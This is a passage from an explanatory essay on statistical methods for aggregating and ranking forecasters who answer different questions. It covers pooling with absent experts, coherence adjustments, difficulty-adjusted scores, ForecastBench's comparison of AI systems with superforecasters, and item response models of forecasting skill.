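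The uncertainty has to widen because C's forecast only partly determines L's view. Suppose L's state has a variance of 1 before anyone reports, and its correlation with C's is 0.9. Knowing C's state leaves L's with a variance of 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. Multiplied by the square of L's weight, this adds 0.03 to the pool's variance. If the two states were uncorrelated, L's would add 0.16. In the earlier example, by contrast, averaging only the forecasters who were present made the pool look far more certain after it had lost one. Carrying forward a forecaster's old distribution has a different fault, because its width reflects what she knew when she made it.

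When a forecaster joins, the model applies the rule in reverse. It gives her a provisional weight and adjusts the other weights, the intercept and the error variance so that the pooled forecast stays the same until her own forecast is taken into account. The researchers tried starting weights of zero, an equal share and, for returning forecasters, their last weight. All three gave nearly the same accuracy.

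### The test on European inflation forecasts

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on one-year-ahead inflation forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey. They used 99 quarters of data from the 16 people who had submitted the most forecasts, none of whom took part every time. They used the first 42 quarters to start up the models, interpolating missing forecasts in the same way for every method. They then evaluated the methods on the other 57 quarters and left the gaps unfilled.

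| Method | Error relative to equal weights | Density score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for whoever is present | 1.00 | 0 |
| Last answer carried forward | 1.03 | −8.5 |
| Forecaster's own average filled in | 1.05 | 2.2 |
| Weights based on inverse past error | 1.13 | −0.9 |
| Hidden states | 0.92 | 33.1 |

The first column of figures compares root mean squared errors, so lower is better. The density score evaluates the whole forecast distribution, and higher is better. It is the sum, over all quarters, of the logarithm of the probability density that a method gave to the actual inflation rate divided by the density that equal weights gave. A total of 33.1 over 57 quarters means that the new method gave the actual rates about 1.8 times as much density as equal weights did, on a geometric average.

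The row for inverse-error weights is doubtful, because the paper's supplement lists errors of 2.068 for that method and 2.069 for equal weights, which would make the ratio 1.00. A later section on performance weights explains why it would not be surprising if such weights failed to help.

An 8% cut in error is respectable against equal weights, which are hard to beat, and the improvement in density forecasts is large. But both gains came mostly from the pandemic and the inflation surge that followed. In calmer years the methods had similar errors, and for part of the middle of the period the new method's density forecasts did worse than those from equal weights.

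During the surge the model also shifted weight sharply onto the intercept, which simple averages don't have. An intercept that corrects a shared error would help even if every expert answered every time. The researchers didn't test their framework without its rules for experts joining and leaving, because it would then have needed a full panel. So it's unclear how much of the gain comes from handling absences well.

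The researchers tested the rule for passing weight to correlated colleagues less rigorously than its description suggests. They did not estimate how closely each pair of forecasters agreed, and in the main test they set the correlation between every pair to 0.99. With that setting, when a forecaster leaves, their weight spreads almost evenly over everyone who remains, apart from a scaling for how uncertain each forecast is.

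The results also depend on the assumed correlation. For inflation, values from 0.5 to 0.99 gave similar results, but zero made the error 13% to 16% larger than equal weights did. For unemployment forecasts from the same survey, zero was the best setting and cut the error by 30% to 38%, while 0.99 gave results between 5% better and 7% worse than equal weights. An organiser choosing the correlation in advance would not have known which setting suited which variable.

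The 16 panelists were also the most regular participants, and people who took part more often in this survey tended to make smaller errors. When the researchers added four more forecasters, the improvement over equal weights at a correlation of 0.99 shrank from 7–8% to 2–4%. The model would have almost no data for estimating the weight of someone with only three forecasts on record.

The transfer of weight can also be learned directly from results. *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* (Vitali and Pinson, 2025) describes a market in which forecasters sell predictions of quantities such as wind power. When a forecast is missing, a learned correction changes the weights on the others, and the market updates the correction after each outcome. This avoids assuming a correlation, but it needs a steady supply of outcomes for questions that the same group forecasts.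 Wind farms provide an outcome every hour, whereas a panel forecasting rare political or economic events may wait years for a few dozen.

### Tracking a crowd that changes every day

Turnover was much faster in the Good Judgment Project. Satopää and colleagues report about 13.5 forecasts a day on an open question, and the typical expert forecast only once on each question she answered. A hidden state for every person would be hopeless with so little data. Their time-series model instead has one hidden state per question, the crowd's belief in log odds, which the day's forecasts reflect imperfectly:

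expert's log odds = b × crowd belief + noise

today's crowd belief = γ × yesterday's crowd belief + shock

The factor b measures bias. Forecasts are too close to 0.5 if b is below 1 and too extreme if it is above 1. The constant γ lets the belief drift toward certainty as the closing date approaches. The researchers estimated the belief with a Kalman filter, a standard technique for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy readings. It works even on days when few people forecast, or none.

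Experts rated their own expertise on each question from 1 to 5, and the model has one b for each rating, shared across all questions. The researchers considered estimating b for each person but decided against it because most people gave only one forecast per question and because they saw no clear way to check the individual estimates.

The forecasts alone can't determine the size of b, because doubling every b and halving the crowd belief would fit them equally well. The researchers therefore fixed one group's b at 1, estimated everything else relative to it, and then rescaled the results to give the best scores on questions with known outcomes.

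Correcting forecasts by group removes one kind of composition jump. Suppose the crowd belief is 2 in log odds, a probability of 0.88, and b is 0.5 for self-declared novices and 0.8 for self-declared experts. If only novices answer on Monday, their average log odds are about 1, a probability of 0.73. If only experts answer on Tuesday, the average is 1.6, or 0.83. The odds-based pool rises by 10 points although the underlying belief is the same, whereas the model recovers 0.88 on both days. The model protects less against losing someone like Eva, because it treats her disagreement with others in her group as noise.

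On questions held out from training, the model had an average Brier score of 0.082 when each question counted equally. A version without the bias terms or rescaling scored 0.089, and a moving average of the probabilities scored 0.102. Most of the improvement over the moving average came from the simpler version, which works in log odds and tracks a hidden belief over time. Adding the bias terms and rescaling improved the score by a further 0.007, which is small compared with the variation in scores from question to question.

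All five groups were underconfident, though the self-declared top experts were the least so. The two lowest groups were hard to tell apart, which the researchers took as a sign that people are poor at judging how little they know about an unfamiliar topic. They stress that these findings are about groups. Individual forecasters in the project were well calibrated overall, and averaging well-calibrated forecasts can itself produce a pooled forecast that is too cautious.

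### Using the logic that connects questions

The methods above fill gaps with forecasts of the same quantity or event. In some tables, questions are logically linked, so an expert's answer to one limits what she could have said about another.

*Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, gives an example with three questions: whether one event will happen, whether a second will, and whether both will. Each of three experts skips one question.

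| | First event | Second event | Both events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.75 | 0.20 | – |
| Bob | 0.60 | – | 0.40 |
| Chris | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mean | 0.675 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Each expert's answers are coherent, meaning that some consistent set of probabilities could produce them. The means are incoherent because they make both events together likelier than the second event alone, which is impossible. This contradiction arises only because different experts answered different questions. Individual experts also contradict themselves, commonly by giving a combination of two events a higher probability than one of the two.

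The remedy is to find the coherent probabilities closest, in squared distance, to all the experts' answers. In the example, this leaves the first event at 0.675 and moves the other two questions to 0.15 each. The result also depends on how many experts answered each question. If four had answered the second question and two the third, with the same means, both would have moved to 0.133.

This adjustment is guaranteed to improve the total Brier score, weighted by the number of answers to each question, whatever happens. Any possible outcome is itself a coherent set of probabilities, made up of zeros and ones. Moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent set brings them closer to every other coherent set, including the one that comes true. For instance, the combined score on the last two questions falls from 0.050 to 0.045 if neither event occurs, and from 1.450 to 1.445 if both do.

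Finding the nearest coherent set for thousands of linked questions can take too much computing to be practical. Predd and colleagues instead corrected small groups of related questions in turn, repeating the cycle until the numbers stopped changing much. This took about ten seconds for a panel with 1,598 forecasts, compared with hours for an earlier method.

They tested it on five panels of 17 to 47 people, including business students forecasting share prices and basketball fans forecasting games. Each person assessed 34 events. The adjusted forecasts beat plain averages in all five panels, by 0.005 to 0.015 on the Brier score in four and by 0.041 in the share-price panel. The share-price gain is less impressive than it looks, because the plain averages there scored 0.286, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, and the adjustment only brought them to 0.245.

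The researchers had assigned the events at random, so the tests don't show how the method works when experts choose which questions to skip. Yet the later journal version, *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, recommends it for that use. The guarantee still holds then, but making the forecasts coherent can't remove the bias that arises when doubters don't answer. A follow-up, *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, covers panels whose members differ in credibility as well as in the questions they answer.

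The method can also penalise an expert for leaving out an answer that her other answers imply. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) considers three possibilities, exactly one of which must be true. One expert gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Another gives the first two 0.2 and 0.6 and leaves out the third, which implies 0.2 for it. The pooled forecast for the third possibility is 0.125, closer to the first expert's forecast than the 0.15 it would have been if the second expert had stated her 0.2. Dividing each expert's influence by the number of her answers reduces the discrepancy but doesn't remove it.

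The organiser can avoid this by filling in every implied answer before pooling. Where an expert's answers imply only a range, the essay's proposal amounts to taking the midpoint. The organiser then treats an expert who gives the first of three possibilities 0.5 and skips the other two as having given each of those 0.25.

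## Comparing experts who answered different questions

Ana and Ben have no questions in common, but each shares two with Cleo. On the AI questions, Ana's mean Brier score is 0.125 and Cleo's is 0.305, so Ana is better by 0.18. On the labour questions, Ben's mean is 0.025 and Cleo's is 0.006, so Ben is worse by about 0.02. Comparing each with Cleo puts Ana first, Cleo second and Ben last. Ben had the best raw score only because the labour questions were easy.

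Adding the two gaps puts Ana ahead of Ben by 0.20. This assumes that Cleo is equally good in both fields. If she knows more about labour markets than about AI, Ben was compared with a stronger forecaster than Ana was, and Ana's true lead is smaller.

Two shared questions are also too few to rule out luck. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, chance gives the gap between their average Brier scores over N shared questions a standard deviation of at most δ/√N. With 100 questions and a typical difference of 0.1, that limit is 0.01, so a gap of more than 0.02 is unlikely to be luck. Ana and Cleo differed by 0.2 on both of their shared questions, which makes the limit 0.14, so a gap of 0.18 could easily be chance. Real contests are often close, and in two tournaments that the paper describes, less than 0.01 separated first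 place from third.

### Linked tables

Without Cleo, nobody could compare Ana with Ben. Ben's raw score is better by 0.10, but that is consistent with any difference in skill. For example, Ana could be the better forecaster by 0.30 if the AI questions were harder by 0.40. Recruiting more machine learning researchers to answer the AI questions and more economists to answer the labour questions would not help, because there would still be nobody who had answered both.

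A forecast table is linked if a chain of shared questions connects every pair of experts. To check, the organiser can mark one expert, the questions she answered, and everyone else who answered any of those questions, then repeat for each newly marked expert until there is no one new to mark. The table is linked if every expert ends up marked. Otherwise, it contains separate groups, and scores from one group can't be used to judge skill in another.

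A link between two experts makes a comparison possible but doesn't guarantee that it is reliable. In the small table, the comparison between Ana and Ben depends entirely on Cleo, so one bad day for her would distort it. Long chains are also noisy. If each link has a standard deviation of 0.02 and the errors are independent, a chain of four links has a standard deviation of 0.04.

An organiser can guarantee a linked table by giving every expert a few common questions. Every pair of experts can then be compared directly, but specialists have to spend time on questions outside their fields, and a handful of questions provides little information. With five common questions and forecasts that typically differ by 0.1, the limit on the standard deviation is still 0.045.

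The alternative is to recruit a few generalists who answer every question. Each specialist then shares all her questions with the generalists, so all her answers can be used in the comparison. This gives a few people a heavy workload. It also relies on the generalists being about equally good in every field, so several with different backgrounds are safer than one.

Random assignment is usually enough to link a table. Karger and colleagues gave each member of the public 20 of 200 questions, so two people shared two questions on average. About 11% of pairs would have shared none, but with 500 people, many chains of shared questions connected those pairs through others. Links mainly need checking when specialists choose their own questions.

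### Scores relative to other forecasters

A forecaster's score usually depends much more on which questions were answered than on who answered them. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, ran 12 configurations of AI forecasting systems on 400 ForecastBench questions, five times each. Differences between questions explained 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between configurations explained less than 3%. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, tested seven language models on 40 ForecastBench questions and found similar shares of 77% and 3%. A panel of people would probably differ more than a set of similar AI systems, but when the shares are this unequal, a slightly easier set of questions can still outweigh a real difference in skill.

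The simplest difficulty adjustment subtracts each question's average score from every forecaster's score on that question. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) does this to compare AI systems that answered different questions. A negative result means that a system beat the average of those that answered. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* instead subtracts the score of a local crowd, the median of the preceding 11 forecasts by different people. This also adjusts for timing, since later forecasters have seen more news.

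The standardised Brier score goes one step further:

standardised score = (forecaster's Brier score − question's mean) / question's standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation come from all the forecasters who answered that question. A score of −1 means a forecaster did one standard deviation better than average. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) used this score to identify the best and worst of about 2,000 forecasters who had chosen their own questions.

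*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) standardised scores separately for each question and each day. If a forecaster joined a question late, the researchers filled in the other forecasters' median score for the days she had missed. She therefore gained little by waiting until the answer was nearly obvious.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives every question a similar influence, even those on which everyone did almost equally well. When only two forecasters answer a question, one always gets −1 and the other +1, so Ben losing to Cleo by 0.0075 on question 4 counts as much as Cleo losing to Ana by 0.20 on question 1.

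Dividing by the standard deviation also weakens the incentive to be honest. Subtracting the crowd's average leaves that incentive intact, because a forecaster cannot change how others scored. But the standard deviation depends on the outcome. Suppose that half of a large crowd forecasts 0.05 and the other half 0.35. The standard deviation of their Brier scores is 0.06 if the event doesn't happen and 0.24 if it does, so an error of a given size counts four times as much if the event doesn't happen. Someone who believes the probability is 0.2 would get her best expected standardised score by reporting about 0.06.

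The forecasting platform Metaculus compares people on a logarithmic scale. Its peer score, as Murphy gives it, is

peer score = 100 × (ln p − ln g)

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened and g is the geometric mean of the probabilities that everyone else gave to it. Higher is better, and zero means doing as well as the others. On question 1, Ana gave 0.6 to the event and Cleo gave 0.4, so Ana's peer score is 41 and Cleo's is −41.

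These measures don't agree about the three experts:

| Measure | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Brier score | 0.125 | 0.025 | 0.156 | Ben, Ana, Cleo |
| Brier score minus question mean | −0.090 | 0.009 | 0.040 | Ana, Ben, Cleo |
| Standardised Brier score | −1 | 1 | 0 | Ana, Cleo, Ben |
| Metaculus peer score (higher is better) | 37 | −9 | −14 | Ana, Ben, Cleo |

Two of the three adjusted measures rank Cleo behind Ben, although she beat him on both questions they shared. This happens because half of her comparisons are with Ana, a strong forecaster, whereas Ben is compared only with Cleo. The standardised score ranks them correctly here only because it ignores the size of each win. In general, all three measures penalise people for answering questions that attract good forecasters.

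### The two-way fixed-effects model

The remedy is to estimate the experts' skill and the questions' difficulty at the same time. The two-way fixed-effects model does this by treating each score as a sum:

score of expert i on question j = μ + aᵢ + dⱼ + error

Here μ is the overall average, aᵢ is the effect of expert i, and dⱼ is the effect of question j. With Brier scores, a negative aᵢ means the expert is a better forecaster than average, and a positive dⱼ means the question is harder than average. The best estimates minimize the sum of the squared errors.

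Murphy describes a simple way to estimate the effects of questions and experts. One first estimates each question's effect by averaging the scores on it after subtracting the current estimates of the experts' effects. One then estimates each expert's effect by averaging her scores after subtracting the questions' effects. Repeating these two steps leads to the best fit.

For the small table, the first round starts with no information about the experts, so it gives the same figures as subtracting the question means: −0.090 for Ana, 0.009 for Ben and 0.040 for Cleo. The second round adjusts for the fact that only the two weaker forecasters answered the labour questions. Those questions must have been easier than their average scores suggested, which makes Ben's scores on them less impressive. By the third round he has fallen behind Cleo, and the estimates settle at −0.126 for Ana, 0.054 for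 Cleo and 0.073 for Ben. The gaps between successive estimates, 0.18 and 0.02, match those from the direct comparisons.

The equation also shows why a table has to be linked. Adding 0.1 to every expert's effect and subtracting 0.1 from every question's effect leaves the fit unchanged, so the data can't determine the absolute level of either. Murphy fixes the level by making the effects of each kind add up to zero. Without Cleo, each half of the table could be shifted separately in this way. Ana's effect could rise by any amount while the effects of her two questions fell by the same amount, and nothing would change for Ben, so her position relative to him would be arbitrary.

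Some versions of the model treat the questions' effects as random draws from a bell curve. These versions produce a ranking even without Cleo, but the ranking then depends on the assumption that the AI and labour questions came from the same distribution of difficulty, which is what's in doubt. Software may not warn the user of this, so it's worth checking the links before fitting the model.

If every expert answers every question, the fixed-effects ranking is the same as the ranking by raw scores.

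The model's main weakness is that it adds skill and difficulty, so the gap between two experts is the same on every question. For the small table, it gives an average expert expected Brier scores of −0.04 and −0.06 on questions 3 and 4, but a Brier score can't be below zero. Its estimates also put Ana 0.18 ahead of Cleo on every question. Cleo averaged 0.006 on questions 3 and 4, so the model implies that Ana would have averaged an impossible −0.17. Item response models, covered in the next section, also estimate discrimination, which lets some questions separate forecasters more than others.

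### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

ForecastBench is a large benchmark in which people and AI systems answer different questions. It releases 500 questions every two weeks. Half are market questions from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and half are dataset questions about data series such as share prices and temperatures. The superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, but new AI systems keep joining.

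In 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explained that raw Brier scores had worked as a ranking while everyone answered the same questions but broke down once they didn't. They replaced them with a difficulty-adjusted score:

adjusted score = Brier score − question's difficulty + average difficulty

The difficulty of a market question is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the price was 0.6 and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.16. A forecaster who said 0.7 has a Brier score of 0.09, so her score before adding back the average is −0.07. A second forecaster gave 0.05 to an event that the market priced at 0.02 and that didn't happen. His Brier score is much better, at 0.0025, but the market's was 0.0004, so his score before adding back the average is +0.0021. The adjusted score ranks the first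 forecaster higher because she did better than the market and he did worse.

Market prices in effect link the forecasters on these questions, as Cleo did, because every question has one. Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty with a two-way fixed-effects model, and the links have to come from the forecasters. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, shares no questions with the superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues note that the comparison between them is therefore extrapolated through the models that took part in between.

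Those intermediate models are imperfect links because their knowledge goes out of date while the questions stay current. If an old model gets worse at forecasting, the fixed-effects model will attribute its decline to harder questions. ForecastBench therefore excludes models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past the end of their training data. As a result, more intermediate models are needed to connect the 2024 superforecasters to the newest systems.

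When all forecasters answered the same questions, subtracting the market's score doesn't raise the rank of those who know something the market doesn't. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by a developer of forecasting systems, explains that the subtraction changes everyone's score on a question by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. The ranking also stays the same if forecasters answered different questions and a two-way fixed-effects model is then fitted to the scores, because the question's effect absorbs the market's score. The market price affects the ranking only when it replaces the question's effect, as it does on ForecastBench.

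The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reports rank correlations with true skill of 0.91 for the difficulty-adjusted score, 0.81 for peer scores, 0.78 for a score relative to a reference forecast, and 0.64 for raw Brier scores. This is good evidence against using raw scores when forecasters answer different questions. The adjusted score's lead over peer scores is less certain to carry over to real data, because a simulation's results depend on how its designers combine skill and difficulty. The institute did include cases where the questions that were hard for the market differed from those that were hard for the forecasters.

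Since March 2026, the leaderboard has converted these scores to a Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √average score)

A forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets an index of 50, and one with perfect foresight gets 100. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, at first described the index as strictly proper. A reader pointed out that with a single question, the index depends on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which rewards forecasters for overstating their certainty. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the mistake and said it didn't affect the ranking. According to Murphy, the problem shrinks as the number of questions grows.

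When two forecasters have answered enough of the same questions, comparing them on those questions is simpler than adjusting their scores. Murphy's system had a Brier Index of 73.3 over two ForecastBench rounds, while xAI's Grok 4.20, which had answered only the first, had 70.5. On the questions both had answered, the gap shrank from 2.8 points to 1.4, which could easily be due to chance.

### Whether the adjustment is neutral

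Subtracting the market's score from a forecaster's is fair only if the forecaster's edge over the market is about the same on easy and hard questions. For example, a forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25 on every question. She trails the market by 0.20 on a set of questions where its average score is 0.05, but by only 0.05 on a set where its average score is 0.20. She looks much better on the second set without being more skilled.

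Dominus checked for this effect in 423,396 forecasts on market questions whose outcomes were known. When the market's Brier score was 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 higher. The adjustment therefore isn't neutral, because drawing questions that are harder by 0.10 improves the average forecaster's adjusted score by about 0.033.

Dominus found a similar result in a second check, which grouped questions by how far the market price was from 0.5 instead of using the outcomes to define difficulty. Forecasters did best relative to the market when its price was closest to 0.5, and the gap between the extreme groups was 0.035.

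That is twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. On the 57 market questions with known outcomes, their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market price had 0.1003, a lead of 0.0173. A favourable mix of questions could have produced a lead of that size, so Dominus estimated how much the mix had mattered. It used the difficulty pattern of the 90 strongest entries, because superforecasters resemble them more than they resemble the average entry. For those 90 entries, the gap between the extreme groups was only 0.013.

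Correcting for the mix of questions changed the superforecasters' lead from 0.0173 to 0.0179. They had answered fewer near-certain questions than the AI systems, which helped them, but also more questions of middling certainty, which hurt them about as much. Their lead therefore stands, but the two effects cancelled by chance and may not do so for another group of forecasters.

### The parity claim

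The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. A test of the hypothesis that Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16.

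High p-values mean the data are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with moderate differences in either direction. Dominus puts the 95% interval for the superforecasters' lead over the market at 0.002 to 0.035, and for Cassi's at 0.006 to 0.040. The institute said the results fit parity better than AI superiority. It also warned that the rankings could change as more outcomes came in, and that the comparison with forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

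Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to that comparison in *Not So Fast*, arguing that a fixed set of human forecasts is a poor benchmark for systems that keep improving. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. In an earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, the company had also said that the superforecasters faced many questions under severe time pressure, and that AI developers now know what kinds of dataset questions to expect. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but these are fair points about what the human score represents. Adjusting for question difficulty cannot correct for them, because they concern the conditions under which people forecast, not the questions.

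Another dispute is about copying market prices. Many AI systems see the market price along with each market question, and Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the price in their instructions and found that 442 were significantly worse than the price. None was demonstrably better after correcting for the 527 tests. Submitting that price would have earned a Brier Index of 70.9 on market questions in August 2026. Cassi's system scored 5.7 points above that, and the superforecasters, who had also seen prices, scored 4.7 points above it. If a leaderboard showed the score for submitting the market price, it would be easier to see how much each forecaster had added.

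Readers also need to compare scores from the same date. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although neither their forecasts nor their lead over the market changed. The index fell because ForecastBench adds back the average difficulty of all its market questions, and that average rose 37% as new outcomes came in. Comparing a model's August score with the superforecasters' April score would make the model look almost five points worse than it was.

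The institute planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026. If current AI systems answer the same questions, the organisers can compare them with the superforecasters directly, rather than through a chain of older models.

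## Item response models of forecasting ability

The fixed-effects model implied an impossible Brier score for Ana on the labour questions because it assumed that she would beat Cleo by the same margin on every question. That assumption also fails on school exams, where strong and weak students both get the easiest questions right and differ mainly on harder ones. Researchers in educational testing developed item response models to deal with this. The models estimate each person's ability and each question's difficulty together, on a scale with no upper or lower limit.

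The simplest is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

logit(p) = θ − δ

Here p is the probability that a person answers a question correctly, θ is the person's ability, δ is the question's difficulty, and the logit is the log odds. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of being right. On a question with a difficulty of 0, students with abilities of 1 and 0 have chances of 73% and 50%. On a much easier question, with a difficulty of −3, their chances are 98% and 95%. The same difference in ability therefore makes a difference of 23 percentage points on the first question and only 3 on the second.

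The two-parameter model adds discrimination, which measures how strongly a question separates able people from less able ones:

logit(p) = a(θ − b)

Here b is the difficulty and a is the discrimination. On a question with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, the two students have chances of 88% and 50% of answering correctly. If the discrimination is 0.2 instead, their chances are 55% and 50%, so a right answer is weak evidence of ability. Once the difficulties and discriminations are known, the estimate of a person's ability depends only on a count of her right answers, each weighted by the question's discrimination. A right answer to the question with a discrimination of 2 counts ten times as much as one to the question with a discrimination of 0.2.

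These models don't require every expert to answer the same questions, as long as shared questions link all the experts, directly or through other experts. *Item Response Theory*, a review of the field by Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), connects the models with matrix completion, the problem of reconstructing a table from a fraction of its entries.

### From right answers to probabilities

A forecast of 0.7 is neither right nor wrong, so the exam models can't use it directly. Merkle and colleagues adapted them in their study of the Good Judgment Project's frequent forecasters.

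The researchers start with the probability that each forecaster gave to what happened. If a forecaster gave an event a probability of 0.2 and it didn't happen, this is 0.8, so higher is always better. They then stretch the scale with a probit transformation, which converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.8 becomes 0.84 and 0.98 becomes 2.05. Forecasts of exactly 0 and 1 would become infinite, but in the researchers' data they have values of about −3 and 3.

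The model for the transformed forecast of expert i on question j is

yᵢⱼ = μⱼ + λⱼθᵢ + noise

where μⱼ is the question's average, θᵢ is the expert's ability, and the loading λⱼ is the amount by which ability helps on that question. Suppose a question has an average of 0.5 and a loading of 0.4. The model expects 0.9 from a forecaster with an ability of 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.82, and 0.1 from one with an ability of −1, or 0.54. If the loading were zero, it would expect 0.69 from both. Dividing the loading by the standard deviation of the noise gives the question's discrimination.

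Applied to the small table of three experts, the transformation puts Ana ahead of Cleo by an average of 0.52 on the AI questions. If she kept that lead on the labour questions, she would forecast about 0.04 and 0.02, which are both possible forecasts. But Cleo now beats Ben by 0.40, almost as much as Ana beats Cleo. In Brier scores, Cleo beat Ben by only 0.02, while Ana beat Cleo by 0.18. The probit scale makes the difference between 0.1 and 0.05 look large, and whether that is appropriate depends on what the forecasts are for.

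Forecasting questions also get easier as their deadlines approach, which exam questions don't. Merkle and colleagues therefore replace the fixed average μⱼ with

b₀ + (b₁ − b₀)e^(−b₂t)

where t is the number of days left, b₁ is the question's easiness at the deadline, b₀ is its easiness long before, and b₂ sets the speed of the change. Take invented values of 0 for b₀, 1.5 for b₁ and 0.02 for b₂. An average forecaster would then give the true outcome 0.62 with 80 days left, 0.79 with 30 days left and 0.93 at the end. A forecast of 0.70 is better than average at 80 days and worse than average at 30. In the tournament data, all but one of the questions became easier over time.

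### Ten answers per forecaster

The model assumes that abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which has a useful effect on people with few answers. If the questions' properties are known, the estimate of expert i's ability is

Σ αⱼzᵢⱼ / (1 + Σ αⱼ²)

where αⱼ is a question's discrimination and zᵢⱼ is the distance of her forecast from the question's average, in units of that question's noise. The 1 in the denominator pulls the estimate toward the group average, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose that every question has a discrimination of 0.5 and that her forecasts average half a unit above the norm. Her estimated ability is 0.33 after two answers, 0.71 after ten and 0.96 after a hundred.

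Merkle and colleagues tested how well the model estimates ability from short records. They kept all the forecasts of 90% of their participants but only ten randomly chosen forecasts from each of the others. They estimated the abilities of this second group, then estimated them again from 66 new forecasts per person. They repeated this 20 times with different splits. The table shows the average rank correlation between the first and second estimates.

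| Measure | Correlation between early and late values |
|---|---|
| Mean Brier score | 0.48 |
| Mean standardised Brier score | 0.59 |
| Item response estimate of ability | 0.73 |

The order was the same in all 20 repetitions, which is encouraging for anyone with ten answers per expert. But the researchers checked each measure against its own later value, which shows that the ability estimate is stable, not that it predicts accuracy. A count of how often people forecast 0 or 1 might also be very stable without predicting accuracy.

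The setting was also easier than a typical sparse table. These frequent forecasters had answered nearly every question, so the researchers had ample data for estimating the questions' properties. The researchers also chose the ten forecasts at random, whereas real participants choose which questions to answer.

In a separate test of prediction, the researchers deleted 30% of the forecasts and measured how well the model could reconstruct them. It explained about 43% of the variation, compared with 15% for a model with only question effects and 5% for one with only forecaster effects.

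### Bold forecasters and confident errors

The ability estimate had a rank correlation of only −0.43 with the mean Brier score, but −0.84 with the median. The correlations are negative because lower Brier scores are better. The median doesn't depend on how large the worst errors are, so their size must have little effect on the ability estimate.

Raising a forecast from 0.7 to 0.99 adds 1.8 to the transformed value if the event happens and subtracts 1.8 if it doesn't. The same change lowers the Brier score by 0.09 if the event happens and raises it by 0.49 if it doesn't, so the possible penalty is more than five times the possible improvement. Merkle and colleagues compared the participant with the best Brier score, who hedged when uncertain, with the participant with the highest estimated ability, who made extreme forecasts and was often exactly right on the hardest questions. They found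 the model's tolerance of such risks appealing but conceded that it may not penalise habitual overconfidence enough.

They also acknowledge that the measure isn't proper. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 0.7 chance, her expected transformed value is 0.21 if she reports 0.7, 0.51 if she reports 0.9, and 0.93 if she reports 0.99. She does best by claiming certainty, as she would under a score based on the unsquared gap. The participants didn't know about this measure when they made their forecasts, so it can't have led them to exaggerate. But if an organiser announced it as the basis for prizes, forecasters would have an incentive to do so.

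In a second version of the model, the researchers reduced every forecast to one of five categories: 0, below a half, exactly a half, above a half, and 1. The resulting ability estimates correlated at 0.87 with the original ones. The researchers took this as evidence that their awkward treatment of extreme forecasts had done little harm. It may also mean that the original estimates depended mostly on who was on the right side of 50% and who was willing to say 0 or 1, and little on the finer judgments that matter for pooling.

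### Building in the Brier score

Bo and colleagues argued that people should be judged by the standard they had been given. Participants in the Good Judgment Project knew that the organisers would use Brier scores, so Bo and colleagues built that score into their model.

They rounded each forecast to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, which leaves six possible Brier scores per question. The probability that a forecaster gets the score s is proportional to

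e^(a(1 − s)(θ − b − ρ))

where a and b are again the question's discrimination and difficulty, and ρ is an adjustment for each possible score that is the same on all questions. Ignoring ρ, take a question with a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 0. A forecaster with an ability of 1 has a 28% chance of a perfect score. Someone with an ability of 0 has a 17% chance, and someone with an ability of −1 has a 6% chance.

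In this model, a weighted sum of a person's Brier scores contains all the information about her ability, with each score weighted by the question's discrimination. If the weights were fixed in advance, this sum would be as proper as the Brier score, apart from the rounding. But the model estimates the weights after the outcomes are known, and it seems to give low weights to questions with surprising outcomes. The model fitted poorly on 22 of 157 questions, which had an average discrimination of 0.3, compared with 2.3 overall. These included 13 of the 32 questions on which the status quo changed but only 7 of the 120 on which it held.

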